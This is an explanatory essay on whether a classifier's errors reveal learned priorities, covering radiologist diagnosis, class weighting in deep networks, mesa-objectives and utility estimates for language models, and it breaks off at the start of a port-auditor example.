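Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia, and both consider a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm. They should then diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds 10%. The more skilled radiologist finds 150 X-rays suspicious, and 90 of those patients (60%) have pneumonia. The less skilled one finds 400 suspicious, and 80 of those patients (20%) do. Both radiologists diagnose every patient whose X-ray they find suspicious, since both percentages are above 10%, and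 clear everyone else. The less skilled radiologist makes more than twice as many diagnoses, although both have the same preferences.

The missed cases show that the radiologists differ in skill. The first misses 10 cases and the second misses 20. If they were equally skilled and the second were only more cautious, the second would diagnose the same 150 patients as the first and 250 more, and so would miss at most 10 cases.

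Chan and colleagues applied this reasoning to radiologists whose patients were assigned more or less at random, so each radiologist saw a similar mix of sick and healthy people. They found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases, which differences in caution alone can't explain. In their model, radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so less skilled radiologists compensate by diagnosing more readily. According to SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, the study covered more than 4 million potential cases, and skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

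Chan and colleagues describe skill and preferences as only partially identified. Later visits can reveal missed cases, but they rarely show which of the diagnosed patients were healthy. If 10% of patients are known to have pneumonia, a radiologist who diagnoses it in 150 of 1,000 patients and misses 10 cases must have made 90 correct diagnoses and 60 false alarms. If the share of sick patients is uncertain, the numbers of correct diagnoses and false alarms are uncertain too.

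An analyst who tests two networks on labelled pictures has the complete confusion matrix for each, and can apply the same reasoning to compare them. Network A, from the cat-and-dog matrix, recognises more cats and more dogs than the less trained network B, so a different preference between cats and dogs can't explain the whole difference between the networks. But the comparison doesn't show why A is more accurate on cats than on dogs.

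Signal detection analysis can separate a single observer's skill from their preference. It commonly assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in each group, such as benign and malignant growths. The distance between the curves measures skill, and the point at which the observer starts to answer "malignant" measures preference. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* applied this analysis to six examiners judging ultrasound images of a salivary gland. The two least skilled examiners, with distances of 0.97 and 0.83 compared with 2.52 for the best, were the only ones who leaned towards "malignant". Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but this result resembles the pattern among the radiologists.

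For the cat-and-dog matrix, the same analysis gives a distance of 1.81 standard deviations and a lean towards "cat". An agent with that evidence would choose this lean if recognising a cat were worth about twice as much to it as recognising a dog. But the network that could only tell catlike animals from doglike ones produced exactly this matrix with equal class weights. Its evidence took only two values instead of following the bell curves the analysis assumed, and this error made a difference in difficulty look like a preference.

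### Difficulty as an information cost

Defenders of Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's method could reply that its information cost is meant to account for difficulty. An agent that values ostriches and screens equally may still recognise fewer screens, because learning to tell screens from monitors has a higher information cost.

A classifier can fairly be described as weighing the value of correct labels against the effort of producing them, but the analyst has to infer both from the same choices. Suppose that reaching accuracy a on a class takes effort k × a²/2, measured in the same units as value, where k is the difficulty of the class. If a correct label is worth u, the agent does best by choosing a = u/k. An accuracy of 0.9 on ostriches and 0.3 on screens could mean that the two are equally valuable and screens are three times as difficult, or that they are equally difficult and ostriches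 are three times as valuable. The analyst can infer only the ratio of value to difficulty from accuracy, and so needs a separate measurement of k to find u.

Without a measurement, the analyst can restrict the cost by assuming a formula for it. Under the entropy formula, in which information has a constant price κ, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 how an agent's choices depend on its utilities. For two classes, if wrong labels are worth nothing,

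odds of the correct label for a class = odds of that label overall × exp(u/κ).

In the cat-and-dog matrix, the network labels cats correctly with odds of 90 to 10, or 9, and outputs "cat" overall with odds of 120 to 80, or 1.5. Dividing the first odds by the second gives exp(u(cat)/κ) = 6. For dogs, the odds are 70 to 30 and 80 to 120, so exp(u(dog)/κ) = 3.5. Taking logarithms gives utilities of 1.79κ for cats and 1.25κ for dogs, so the utility for cats is 1.43 times the utility for dogs.

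The matrix now yields a single ratio instead of a range from one-third to seven, but only because the formula assumes that all classes are equally easy to tell apart. Under that assumption, the agent's accuracy can differ between cats and dogs only if it values them differently. For the network with equal class weights, this result is wrong for the same reason as the result from the bell curves. A cost formula that correctly described which animals look alike could give the right answer, but showing that it was correct would require evidence other than the confusion matrix.

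Data augmentation can also break the model's assumption that all the networks share one information cost function. If cropping causes a network to confuse wheels with cars, it has made that distinction harder to learn and so changed the cost function. If the model's cost function is fixed, the change in accuracy has to be attributed to something else, such as a lower utility for wheels. Pattanayak and colleagues compared networks trained on images with different amounts of noise, which may also obscure some classes more than others.

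## Class weights that leave little trace or backfire

A network trained with a large weight on one class can still label pictures almost as if all classes had been weighted equally. The odds rule predicts how a class weight shifts the ideal score for a picture whose class is uncertain, but a large network can fit every picture in its training set, which leaves no uncertainty there for the weight to act on. If the network gives a training picture a 100% probability of being a dog, the odds of "dog" are infinite, and multiplying them by 99 changes nothing.

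### Weights that wear off

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, measured how much of a class weight's effect remains after long training. They trained convolutional networks to tell the 5,000 cats in CIFAR-10's training set from the 5,000 dogs. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. For each weighting, they trained nine networks with different random starting parameters for 1,000 passes through the pictures.

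Early in training, the share of test pictures labelled "dog" depended strongly on the class weight. This dependence weakened as training went on, and by the end the share had no clear relation to the weight. The networks had a test accuracy of 80% to 85% whatever their class weights.

Networks trained with different weightings also tended to agree on which pictures showed dogs. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote among the nine networks for each of the 17 weightings. On an average test picture, 82% of the 17 votes agreed, compared with 78% of nine single networks that had the same weighting but different starting parameters. The weights therefore seem to have mattered no more than the random start. The comparison slightly favors this conclusion, because majority voting removes much of the randomness that makes single networks disagree.

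The same thing happened with automobiles and trucks, and with a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same. Engineers usually train that language model for three or four passes on such a task, but the networks with the most extreme class weights took more than 100 passes to settle. A network trained for the usual time may therefore still show its class weights clearly.

### Why the boundary stops depending on the weights

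The margin of a training picture is the raw score of its true class minus the raw score of the other class. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)), which is almost exactly exp(−margin) once the margin is large. A weight w turns this into

w × exp(−margin) = exp(−(margin − log w)).

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. Once a network classifies every training picture correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its raw scores. The margins grow without limit, so a fixed reduction of 5.5 matters less and less.

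Suppose a network reduces each picture to a single number, and the most doglike cat and the most catlike dog in the training set have the values 0 and 10. The network has to choose a boundary b and a steepness k, so that a picture with value x has a dog score k(x − b) higher than its cat score. If only these two pictures count and dogs have a weight of W, the loss is lowest at about

b = 5 − log W / (2k).

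| Steepness k | Boundary with equal weights | Boundary with a weight of 256 on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.72 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.97 |

Both boundaries end up at the midpoint, as far as possible from the nearest picture of each class, which is called the maximum-margin solution. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent, the step-by-step training procedure, tends towards this solution when a linear classifier can separate the classes. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that class weights don't change this limit.

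Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple reason. Giving a picture a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times. The copies lie in the same place, so they don't move the boundary that is farthest from the nearest pictures. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) extends the result to a class of large nonlinear networks, although the weights may determine which solution training reaches if several have the same margin. These proofs rely on conditions that many practical networks don't meet, such as having no bias terms, so the experiments are better evidence about those networks.

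Training can also approach the limit very slowly. Xu and colleagues show that the distance to it after t training steps shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. At that rate, training would have to continue from 1,000 steps to a million to halve the remaining effect of a weight.

In the example, the weight leaves a trace in the scores but not in the labels. At the midpoint, the dog score exceeds the cat score by log(256)/2, or about 2.8, however steep the network becomes. That gives odds of 16 to 1, so an analyst who applied the odds rule there would see that the loss had favoured dogs but infer a weight of 16 instead of 256. Byrd and Lipton counted labels, so their experiment doesn't show whether the weight leaves such a trace in the scores of real networks.

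### When the weights persist

Stopping training early preserves the effect of class weights because the weights change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could separate the two common digits by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only by step 183. With weights that made up for the difference in frequency, it had improved on all four digits about equally by step 70.

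They explain this with a simplified model in which the features of each training picture can take any value. Distinctions between common classes account for more of the variation in the training labels, so the model learns them sooner. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the model learns to tell them apart about √R times as fast, or 3.2 times as fast for a ratio of 10. Suitable weights make the speeds roughly equal, but the weighted and unweighted models eventually reach the same solution. An analyst who compared weighted networks stopped at different points would see the apparent priority of the rare digits change with training time, even though the loss function was the same.

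Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters also preserves some of the effect. The penalty keeps the raw scores from growing indefinitely. In the example, if it holds the steepness at 1, a weight of 256 keeps the boundary at 2.2, while a weaker penalty that allows a steepness of 10 lets the boundary move to 4.72. How much effect a class weight has therefore depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the importance of the classes. Dropout, which doesn't penalise large parameters, did not preserve the effect. In a residual network, a design with shortcuts between layers, the weights still mattered after 1,000 passes, but only if the network had normalisation layers. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why this was so.

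Class weights also have a lasting effect when a classifier can't fit its training data. Xu and colleagues prove that if the classes overlap, a linear classifier has to get some pictures wrong, so the weights permanently affect where its boundary lies. But when Byrd and Lipton mislabelled 5% of the training pictures, their large network could still fit every picture, and the weights again made little difference.

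Wang and colleagues changed the loss so that it falls in proportion to 1/margin when the margin is large. Multiplying every large margin by ten then divides every term by ten and leaves the balance between the classes unchanged. In the example, a weight of 256 on dogs makes the dog's distance from the boundary √256 = 16 times the cat's, and the boundary stays at 0.59 however steep the network becomes.

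They tested this loss on CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data and equal numbers in the test set. The weights were 10 to 1 in favour of dogs, or about 32 to 1 in the "larger weights" row. Each figure is the average test accuracy of ten networks.

| Training | Cross-entropy | Loss that falls as 1/margin |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Weights | 57.8% | 60.4% |
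| Larger weights | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| Weights, stopped early | 62.5% | 63.4% |

The networks in the first three rows trained until they fitted every training picture. Weights helped under the new loss, and larger weights helped more. With cross-entropy, they helped only when training stopped early. Wang and colleagues attribute the better result for cross-entropy without weights to large differences between runs, although the gap of 2.7 points is about three times its standard error. Their theory also shows that the size of a weight has no fixed meaning. In the case they analyse, a weight close to the cube of the imbalance guarantees a low error. For ten cats per dog, that weight is 1,000, whereas the odds rule gives 10.

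Changing the class frequencies has a more lasting effect than changing the weights. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cats or dogs from the training set, the network labelled more pictures as the class they had left intact, and weights meant to compensate didn't restore the balance. Unlike reweighting, removing pictures can change which ones lie closest to the boundary. The odds rule treats frequencies and weights as interchangeable, so it fails here. Zhu and colleagues' method recovered class frequencies from CIFAR-10 networks, but it may not recover class weights from networks trained until they fit every picture.

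### Choosing a label and learning to tell classes apart

A weight that reaches the outputs may have changed which label the network gives when the evidence is mixed, how good its features are, or both. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) separated these effects for collections in which some classes have more than a thousand training pictures and others only five. Engineers commonly show the network rare classes more often during training, which raises accuracy on those classes, but it was unclear whether this improved the network's features or only made it readier to output the rare labels.

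Kang and colleagues trained networks with several sampling schemes, froze the features, and adjusted only the last layer to treat the classes evenly. Training on the pictures at their natural, unequal frequencies produced the best features. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining the last layer on balanced batches, with the features frozen, helped even after training with a loss that corrects for class frequencies. It raised accuracy on the rarest classes by 5 to 10 points in the main comparisons on four collections. The features already contained information about rare classes that the final scores did not reflect.

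Autor and colleagues treat the same distinction as a problem of incentives. They say that a classifier performs two tasks, choosing, which turns information about a picture into scores and a label, and learning, which finds features that tell the classes apart. A single loss guides both. A class weight gives the right incentive for choosing, since a network that should avoid missing pneumonia ought to output "pneumonia" readily, but they argue that the same weight can reduce the incentive for learning.

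Their argument starts from a group of X-rays that look the same to the network, a fraction q of which show pneumonia. The odds rule gives the best score p for this group, and that score gives the lowest loss the network can achieve with what it knows. The derivative of this lowest loss with respect to q is

−w_1 log p + w_0 log(1 − p),

where w_1 is the weight on pneumonia and w_0 the weight on its absence. Raising w_1 increases the first term directly, but it also pushes p towards 1, which brings log p closer to zero.

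Suppose q is 0.8. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the best score is 0.8 and the derivative is −0.69, so better evidence that raised q to 0.81 would lower the loss by about 0.007. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the best score is 0.997 and the derivative is −0.057, so the same improvement would lower the loss by only about 0.0006. If pneumonia had all the weight, the network could reach a loss of zero by outputting 1 for every X-ray, without learning anything.

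Doubling both weights doubles the derivative, but Autor and colleagues point out that this would not help in practice because engineers would have to make the training steps smaller to compensate.

### Weighted training against later adjustment

Autor and colleagues compared two ways of preparing a classifier for a user who cares 99 times as much about one class as about any other. In the first, the loss includes the class weights throughout training. In the second, the network trains with equal weights, and the analyst then multiplies its scores by the class weights and rescales them to add up to 1. They evaluated both classifiers on test pictures using the weighted loss. Because the adjustment already accounts for the weights when choosing a class, any advantage for the second classifier should come from what it learned in training.

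For the X-rays, they trained 121-layer networks on images with at most one finding. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on another large dataset. They ran every comparison five times and recorded each run's best test result at any point in training. This makes both methods look slightly better than they are, but it doesn't obviously favour either.

The table shows the averages. A lower weighted loss is better. Classification utility counts the correct final labels, each weighted by its class weight, so higher is better.

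| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
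| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Training without weights and adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss for every class, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. Its worst run had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training for every class except infiltration, where the average loss was only 1.4% lower and the two methods' ranges overlapped. Autor and colleagues also tried weights that made up for the different frequencies of the X-ray classes, and the adjusted networks again had the lower loss, 0.696 against 0.723.

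The labels differed much less than the scores. Utility rose by 5.8% for pneumonia and 0.1% for cats, and was unchanged to three decimal places for cardiomegaly and infiltration. A better score changes a label only if it changes which class ranks first. The pneumonia figure is uncertain because the test set should contain only about 55 X-rays with that label, so each one affects the result substantially. An analyst who saw only the labels would usually find little difference between the two methods.

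The weights still had an effect in these networks. For pneumonia, both methods reached their lowest loss within the first ten passes. Weighted training improved the networks' choices, as intended, with a clearly lower weighted loss than unweighted training without the adjustment.

It is less certain that weaker incentives to learn explain the rest. The derivative alone doesn't give the value of a new feature, because a feature that raises the probability of pneumonia for some X-rays must lower it for others. The table below shows how much a network would gain from three such features, with pneumonia and no pneumonia as the only two classes. Autor and colleagues do not report these calculations.

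| Share with the disease | What the new feature finds | Fall in loss, equal weights | Fall in loss, weights of 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One half with 20%, the other with 80% | 28% | 15% |
| 10.5% | A fifth with 30%, the rest with 5.6% | 12% | 10% |
| 0.3% | A tenth with 2%, the rest with 0.11% | 14% | 27% |

The heavy weight reduces the reward for learning in the first two rows but nearly doubles it in the third. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that a weight can increase this reward when probabilities are extreme. In their training data, 10.5% of the X-rays showed infiltration and 0.3% showed pneumonia. Given these rates, the weight should have done more harm for infiltration, but the experiment found far more harm for pneumonia.

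Noise may also explain the poorer learning on the X-rays. Fewer than about 200 of the roughly 64,000 training images showed pneumonia, and the network trained on batches of 16. A pneumonia X-ray would appear in about one batch in twenty and, with a weight of 99, dominate it. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation from statistics, that weighting observations unequally makes estimates less precise. They object that, if this were the cause, unweighted training should have done better even without the adjustment, and it didn't. But unadjusted scores are wrong for the weighted loss however much the network has learned, so this comparison can't rule out noise.

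The result for cats is harder to attribute to noise, because a batch of 512 pictures contained about 50 cats. The network was already nearly perfect on the other classes, so most of what it still had to learn was about pictures that could plausibly show a cat or something else. On those pictures, a heavy weight does reduce the reward. The incentive explanation is therefore more convincing for cats than for pneumonia.

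The number of classes may matter too. When Caplin and colleagues trained networks on just two classes, pneumonia and no pneumonia, weighted training did slightly worse. Autor and colleagues suggest that the harm grows with the complexity of the task.

### What happens to a ranking by accuracy

A network can therefore learn the class with the largest weight in the loss less well than it would have under equal weights, even if its accuracy on that class goes up. Suppose a network trained with equal weights recognises 85 of 100 cats and 85 of 100 dogs. A second network, trained with a heavy weight on dogs, learns cruder features and outputs "dog" for 95 of the dogs and 60 of the cats. Ranking the classes by accuracy puts dogs first, at 95% against 40% for cats, which matches the weights. But the second network recognises more dogs than the first only because it outputs "dog" more often. If someone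 adjusted the first network until it also mislabelled 60 cats, it might recognise 98 dogs.

If training continues until the weight's effect fades, the second network may end up with about 85% accuracy on both animals, which would suggest that the loss weighted them equally. Classes with extra weight can even have the lowest accuracy, as the hardest ImageNet classes still did when Cui and colleagues gave them more weight in the loss.

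## From a ranking to a claim about what the network has learned

For VGG16, one of the convolutional networks they studied, Pattanayak and colleagues report that classifying trucks correctly has about a hundred times the priority of classifying ships correctly. Anyone who takes this as a fact about what the network has learned relies on five premises:

1. The network's labels fit a utility function.
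2. The data identify that function well enough to put trucks above ships.
3. The ranking is stable, so it stays the same when something unrelated to priorities changes.
4. Incentives in training caused the ranking.
5. Something inside the network corresponds to the ranking and guides the network's outputs.

### What would establish each premise

An analyst solves the inequalities to show that the utilities fit. An objector can accept this without giving up the objection, because equal utilities also fit any network that gets more than half of every class right on a balanced test set.

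To show from the data that trucks rank above ships, the analyst would have to show that the lowest ratio of u(truck) to u(ship) that passes the test exceeds 1. If only correct labels have value, comparing the two classes directly gives a lowest ratio above 1 only when more of the images the network labels "truck" show ships than trucks. No reasonably accurate network makes that many errors. Someone who raises this objection can still accept that confidence scores might identify a ranking where labels don't.

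Testing whether a ranking is stable requires training the network again. Pattanayak and colleagues report one ranking for each combination of five network designs and three schedules for reducing the step size during training, and trucks rank above ships in only seven of the fifteen. Even if trucks had ranked above ships every time, difficulty could explain it, because the same classes tend to be hard for networks of different designs.

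To test the claim about training incentives, engineers need to change only the class weights and see whether the ranking changes with them. Weights sometimes shift a network's outputs, as they did for the chest X-rays, but that doesn't establish that they explain this ranking. Pattanayak and colleagues describe no class weights, and CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so their networks had no obvious incentive to favour trucks.

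The last premise concerns mechanism, and someone can reject it while accepting all the others.

### Same labels, different mechanisms

Suppose three hospitals use different programs to detect pneumonia. Hospital A's engineers trained the network with equal class weights, and a line of code outside the network outputs "pneumonia" whenever the score passes 0.1. Hospital B's engineers gave pneumonia a weight of 9 in the loss and kept the usual threshold of 0.5. Hospital C's network computes the odds of pneumonia in one layer, multiplies them by a stored value of 9 in the next, and converts the result back into a score between 0 and 1. Its threshold is also 0.5.

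If the scores are ideal, all three programs output "pneumonia" when its probability exceeds 10%, so an auditor could not tell from any set of labels which program a hospital had. An agent that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm would use the same threshold, so it is a correct as-if model of all three. But Hospital A could remove the priority by editing one line of code, without changing the network. At Hospital B, training may have spread the effect of the weight over millions of parameters or put most of it in a single bias term. Only Hospital C's network is known to compute its output using a separate value for the disease.

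In their first paper, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy wrote that deep networks "behave equivalently" to rationally inattentive utility maximizers. Their theorem supports this only for confusion matrices. It does not show whether a network computes expected utilities when it produces a label.

### The case for a model that only predicts

A model can be useful without describing a mechanism, and Pattanayak and colleagues defend theirs largely as a useful one. They point out that it replaces hundreds of thousands of network parameters with a few hundred numbers, and that it can predict a network's accuracy without anyone training the network.

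They tested this by adding random noise to the training pictures at eleven levels and fitting a utility function to the networks trained at each level. To predict the accuracy at a noise level halfway between two others, they averaged the utility functions for those two levels and computed what an agent with the averaged function would do. The mean error was between 2.7 and 4.1 percentage points, depending on the network design. The largest error for any class was 5.9 points, hence their claim of more than 94% accuracy.

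This result would be more persuasive if it were compared with a simpler method. If a network recognises 70% of deer at one noise level and 66% at another, anyone can guess 68% for a level in between without using utilities. Pattanayak and colleagues instead discuss interpolating between the networks' parameters, which they call intractable.

The model also describes a confusion matrix less compactly than it seems to. With ten classes, the matrix has 90 free entries, because each row has to add up to 1. The version of the model used for prediction has 101 unknowns per network.

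The model also does not always give a definite prediction. For the cat-and-dog networks A and B with equal utilities, the reconstructed cost function makes every level of accuracy equally good for the agent. Separate utilities can narrow the options, but the software may still have to choose among several equally good ones.

A better record of predictions would justify using the model to forecast accuracy at similar noise levels. A learned objective should also help predict what a system does in situations unlike those it was trained on, and these experiments don't test that.

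### Can a one-pass classifier have a learned objective?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) is the usual starting point for this question. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. When training produces such a system, they call its objective the mesa-objective. This is a strict version of a learned objective, as the term is used here. They distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which an observer would, under ideal conditions, infer from the system's behaviour.

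Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle, so an observer could describe it as maximizing the amount of water inside. But the cap runs no search, and the optimizing was done by the person who designed it. They note that arguably anything has a behavioral objective, even if only the trivial one of doing whatever it does.

The distinction matters when circumstances change. Suppose engineers train a program to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behaviour in training is the same either way. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, a program that had learned to reach red things would go to those objects instead of the doors.

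Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers "are not, in general, themselves performing optimization". A typical classifier applies a fixed series of arithmetic steps to a picture. It doesn't propose a label, work out the consequences and try another. Choosing the highest of ten scores could be called a small search, though the code that does this is usually outside the network. The scores can also be just estimates of probability, with no separate measure of how valuable each label is. If choosing the highest score were enough, every classifier would be an optimizer, and the term wouldn't help us distinguish one classifier from another.

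The phrase "in general" leaves room for exceptions, though, and Hubinger and colleagues say that optimization could in principle arise in any sufficiently expressive learned system. A network with many layers could use some layers to propose interpretations of a picture and later layers to compare them, all in one pass. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary for a coherent objective. Hospital C's network might qualify under a looser definition that requires only a represented goal that guides outputs, because it stores a value for pneumonia and uses it.

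Some people would hesitate to call a stored multiplier a goal. That disagreement is partly about words, and it is more useful to ask whether a given network contains one. No published evidence shows that the CIFAR-10 networks do. They also seem unlikely to search over plans, since their only action is to output a label.

### Tests that would separate the claims

The most direct test of either method would use secret class weights. One team would train some networks with random class weights and others with equal weights, then give a second team only the networks' outputs for labelled pictures. The second team would try to rank the classes by weight. The networks should differ in training time, because the effect of a weight can fade, and in class frequencies, because these can be mistaken for weights. If the second team also reported strong rankings for the networks with equal weights, its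 method would be producing priorities that training did not supply.

Nobody appears to have published this test for image classifiers. The closest results are Zhu and colleagues' estimates of known class shares and the calibration curves that Caplin and colleagues computed from known weights. Autor and colleagues trained weighted networks that would suit a first attempt, but they compared the networks' performance and didn't try to recover the weights.

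A similar test does exist for language models. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, further trained a model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices between investments then closely matched those levels. This shows that training can install a known preference that a utility estimate detects. The task was easier than recovering secret weights, because Buchanan and Foster knew the targets and used the same utility formula in training and estimation.

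Repeating the training with different random initial parameters would show how much of a ranking is due to chance. To reflect the class weights used in training, the ranking would have to differ more between networks trained with different class weights than between networks that differ only in their initial parameters. Byrd and Lipton made this kind of comparison for networks classifying cats and dogs, and found that after long training the class weights made no more difference than the initial parameters.

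Changing the class frequencies in the test set adds little evidence about priorities, because a fixed network labels each picture as before. Engineers could instead retrain the last layer on a new mixture of classes. An analyst who didn't know about the new mixture would mistake its effect for a change in priorities. Dividing the estimated weight ratio by the known change in class frequency should bring it back to its old value. If the ranking still changes after this correction, it doesn't reflect a lasting priority.

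With a language model, an analyst can change the apparent frequencies by stating a probability in the instructions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in a study of medical diagnosis, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They asked models how probable a disease was and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From the answers, they estimated how much more weight each model gave to avoiding a missed case than to avoiding a false alarm. They measured beliefs separately to avoid mistaking a wrong belief for a preference. They then gave the models correct probabilities and compared the change in their decisions with the change predicted from the estimates.

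Yamin and colleagues found substantial but imperfect consistency. All the models they tested did poorly at describing the costs that best explained their own decisions, and at adopting costs they were given. A stated probability may also differ from whatever the model uses to decide, although asking for probabilities in other ways changed the results little.

Testing the last premise requires examining activations, the numbers a network computes internally for a particular input. A common tool is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that an analyst fits to predict some quantity. A good fit on only ten image classes proves very little, because a probe with several hundred activations to combine can usually reproduce any ten utilities exactly, even random numbers. The analyst would need many more classes, with some held back for testing, or many networks with different known weights.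 They would also have to change the activations the probe relies on and check that the labels shift as the ranking predicts. Pattanayak and colleagues treat the network as a black box, so their results are not evidence for or against this premise.

### Utilities inferred for language models

Researchers have looked for utilities in activations in language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which they preferred. They assumed that each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with variance σ², so that

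P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

A language model's choices between pairs of options identify a ranking far better than an image classifier's confusion matrix can. The analyst can ask the language model whether it prefers x or y, and each answer is evidence against the rankings that contradict it. An image classifier, by contrast, is never given a choice between classifying a truck correctly and classifying a ship correctly.

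In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Linear probes also predicted the fitted utilities from activations, more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. The probes are good evidence that the activations contain information about the ranking, but they don't show that the model uses it to choose. A probe might instead be detecting how pleasant each description sounds.

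Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, applied the rational inattention test to language models. They describe self-attention, the step in which a model weighs different parts of a text against each other, as a special type of rational inattention. But the test uses only the true states and the model's actions, so a good fit would not be evidence about self-attention. The test would also only place bounds on the model's utilities, as it does for a classifier.

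Critics often object that these preferences shift with wording and presentation. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and combine the answers, which keeps a bias towards "option A" from affecting the ranking but also hides the strength of that bias. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments. The models ranked the investments consistently and avoided options that were worse in every respect, but moving an option within the list could change its estimated value. Adding a clearly inferior third option could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. The order of preferences was therefore more stable than their strength. Exchange rates depend on strength, so this is a particular problem for estimates such as Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

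The effect of wording depends on the model and the question. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated what models would pay for hotel features under rephrased prompts. The estimates were fairly stable for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more spread out for GPT-4o. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimates for some features varied so much that a few were negative. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that wording moderately affected the values models reported for themselves but hardly changed their decisions in concrete scenarios.

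Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found evidence against a single ranking. They repeatedly asked seven language models to compare items in pairs. If one ranking plus equal random noise explained the answers, a model that chose x over y 60% of the time and y over z 60% of the time would choose x over z at least 60% of the time. The models violated this rule more than chance allows, even when the prompt and the order of the options were fixed. In many cases, a mixture of several rankings predicted the answers better than a single ranking.

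This doesn't by itself refute Mazeika and colleagues' formula, which gives each outcome its own variance and so can break the 60% rule. But the formula can't produce a cycle, and Chawla and colleagues report one. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. Some of the inconsistency may have little to do with values, since the models were also inconsistent when they compared the populations of cities. Chawla and colleagues say the models choose as if they followed these rankings, and claim no mechanism.

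*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. No single utility function could reproduce language models' estimates of how much a person would pay for things. These estimates concern someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own.

A model can also rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks high. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the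 text written for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, a rate indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect, though direct instructions to make an effort improved the writing in 25 of them.

The models may not have treated the promised funding as real. But the promise had some effect, because the writing got worse when the promise named a harmful cause. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Both findings can be true if the fitted utilities describe how a model answers questions about what is better but have little influence on how well it does other work.

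### An auditor misled by a ranking

Suppose a port uses a classifier to tell trucks from ships in pictures, and an auditor has to find out whether it gives ships too little priority. The auditor tests it on 1,000 pictures of each. The classifier labels 995 trucks correctly and 5 as ships, and 980 ships correctly and 20 as trucks.

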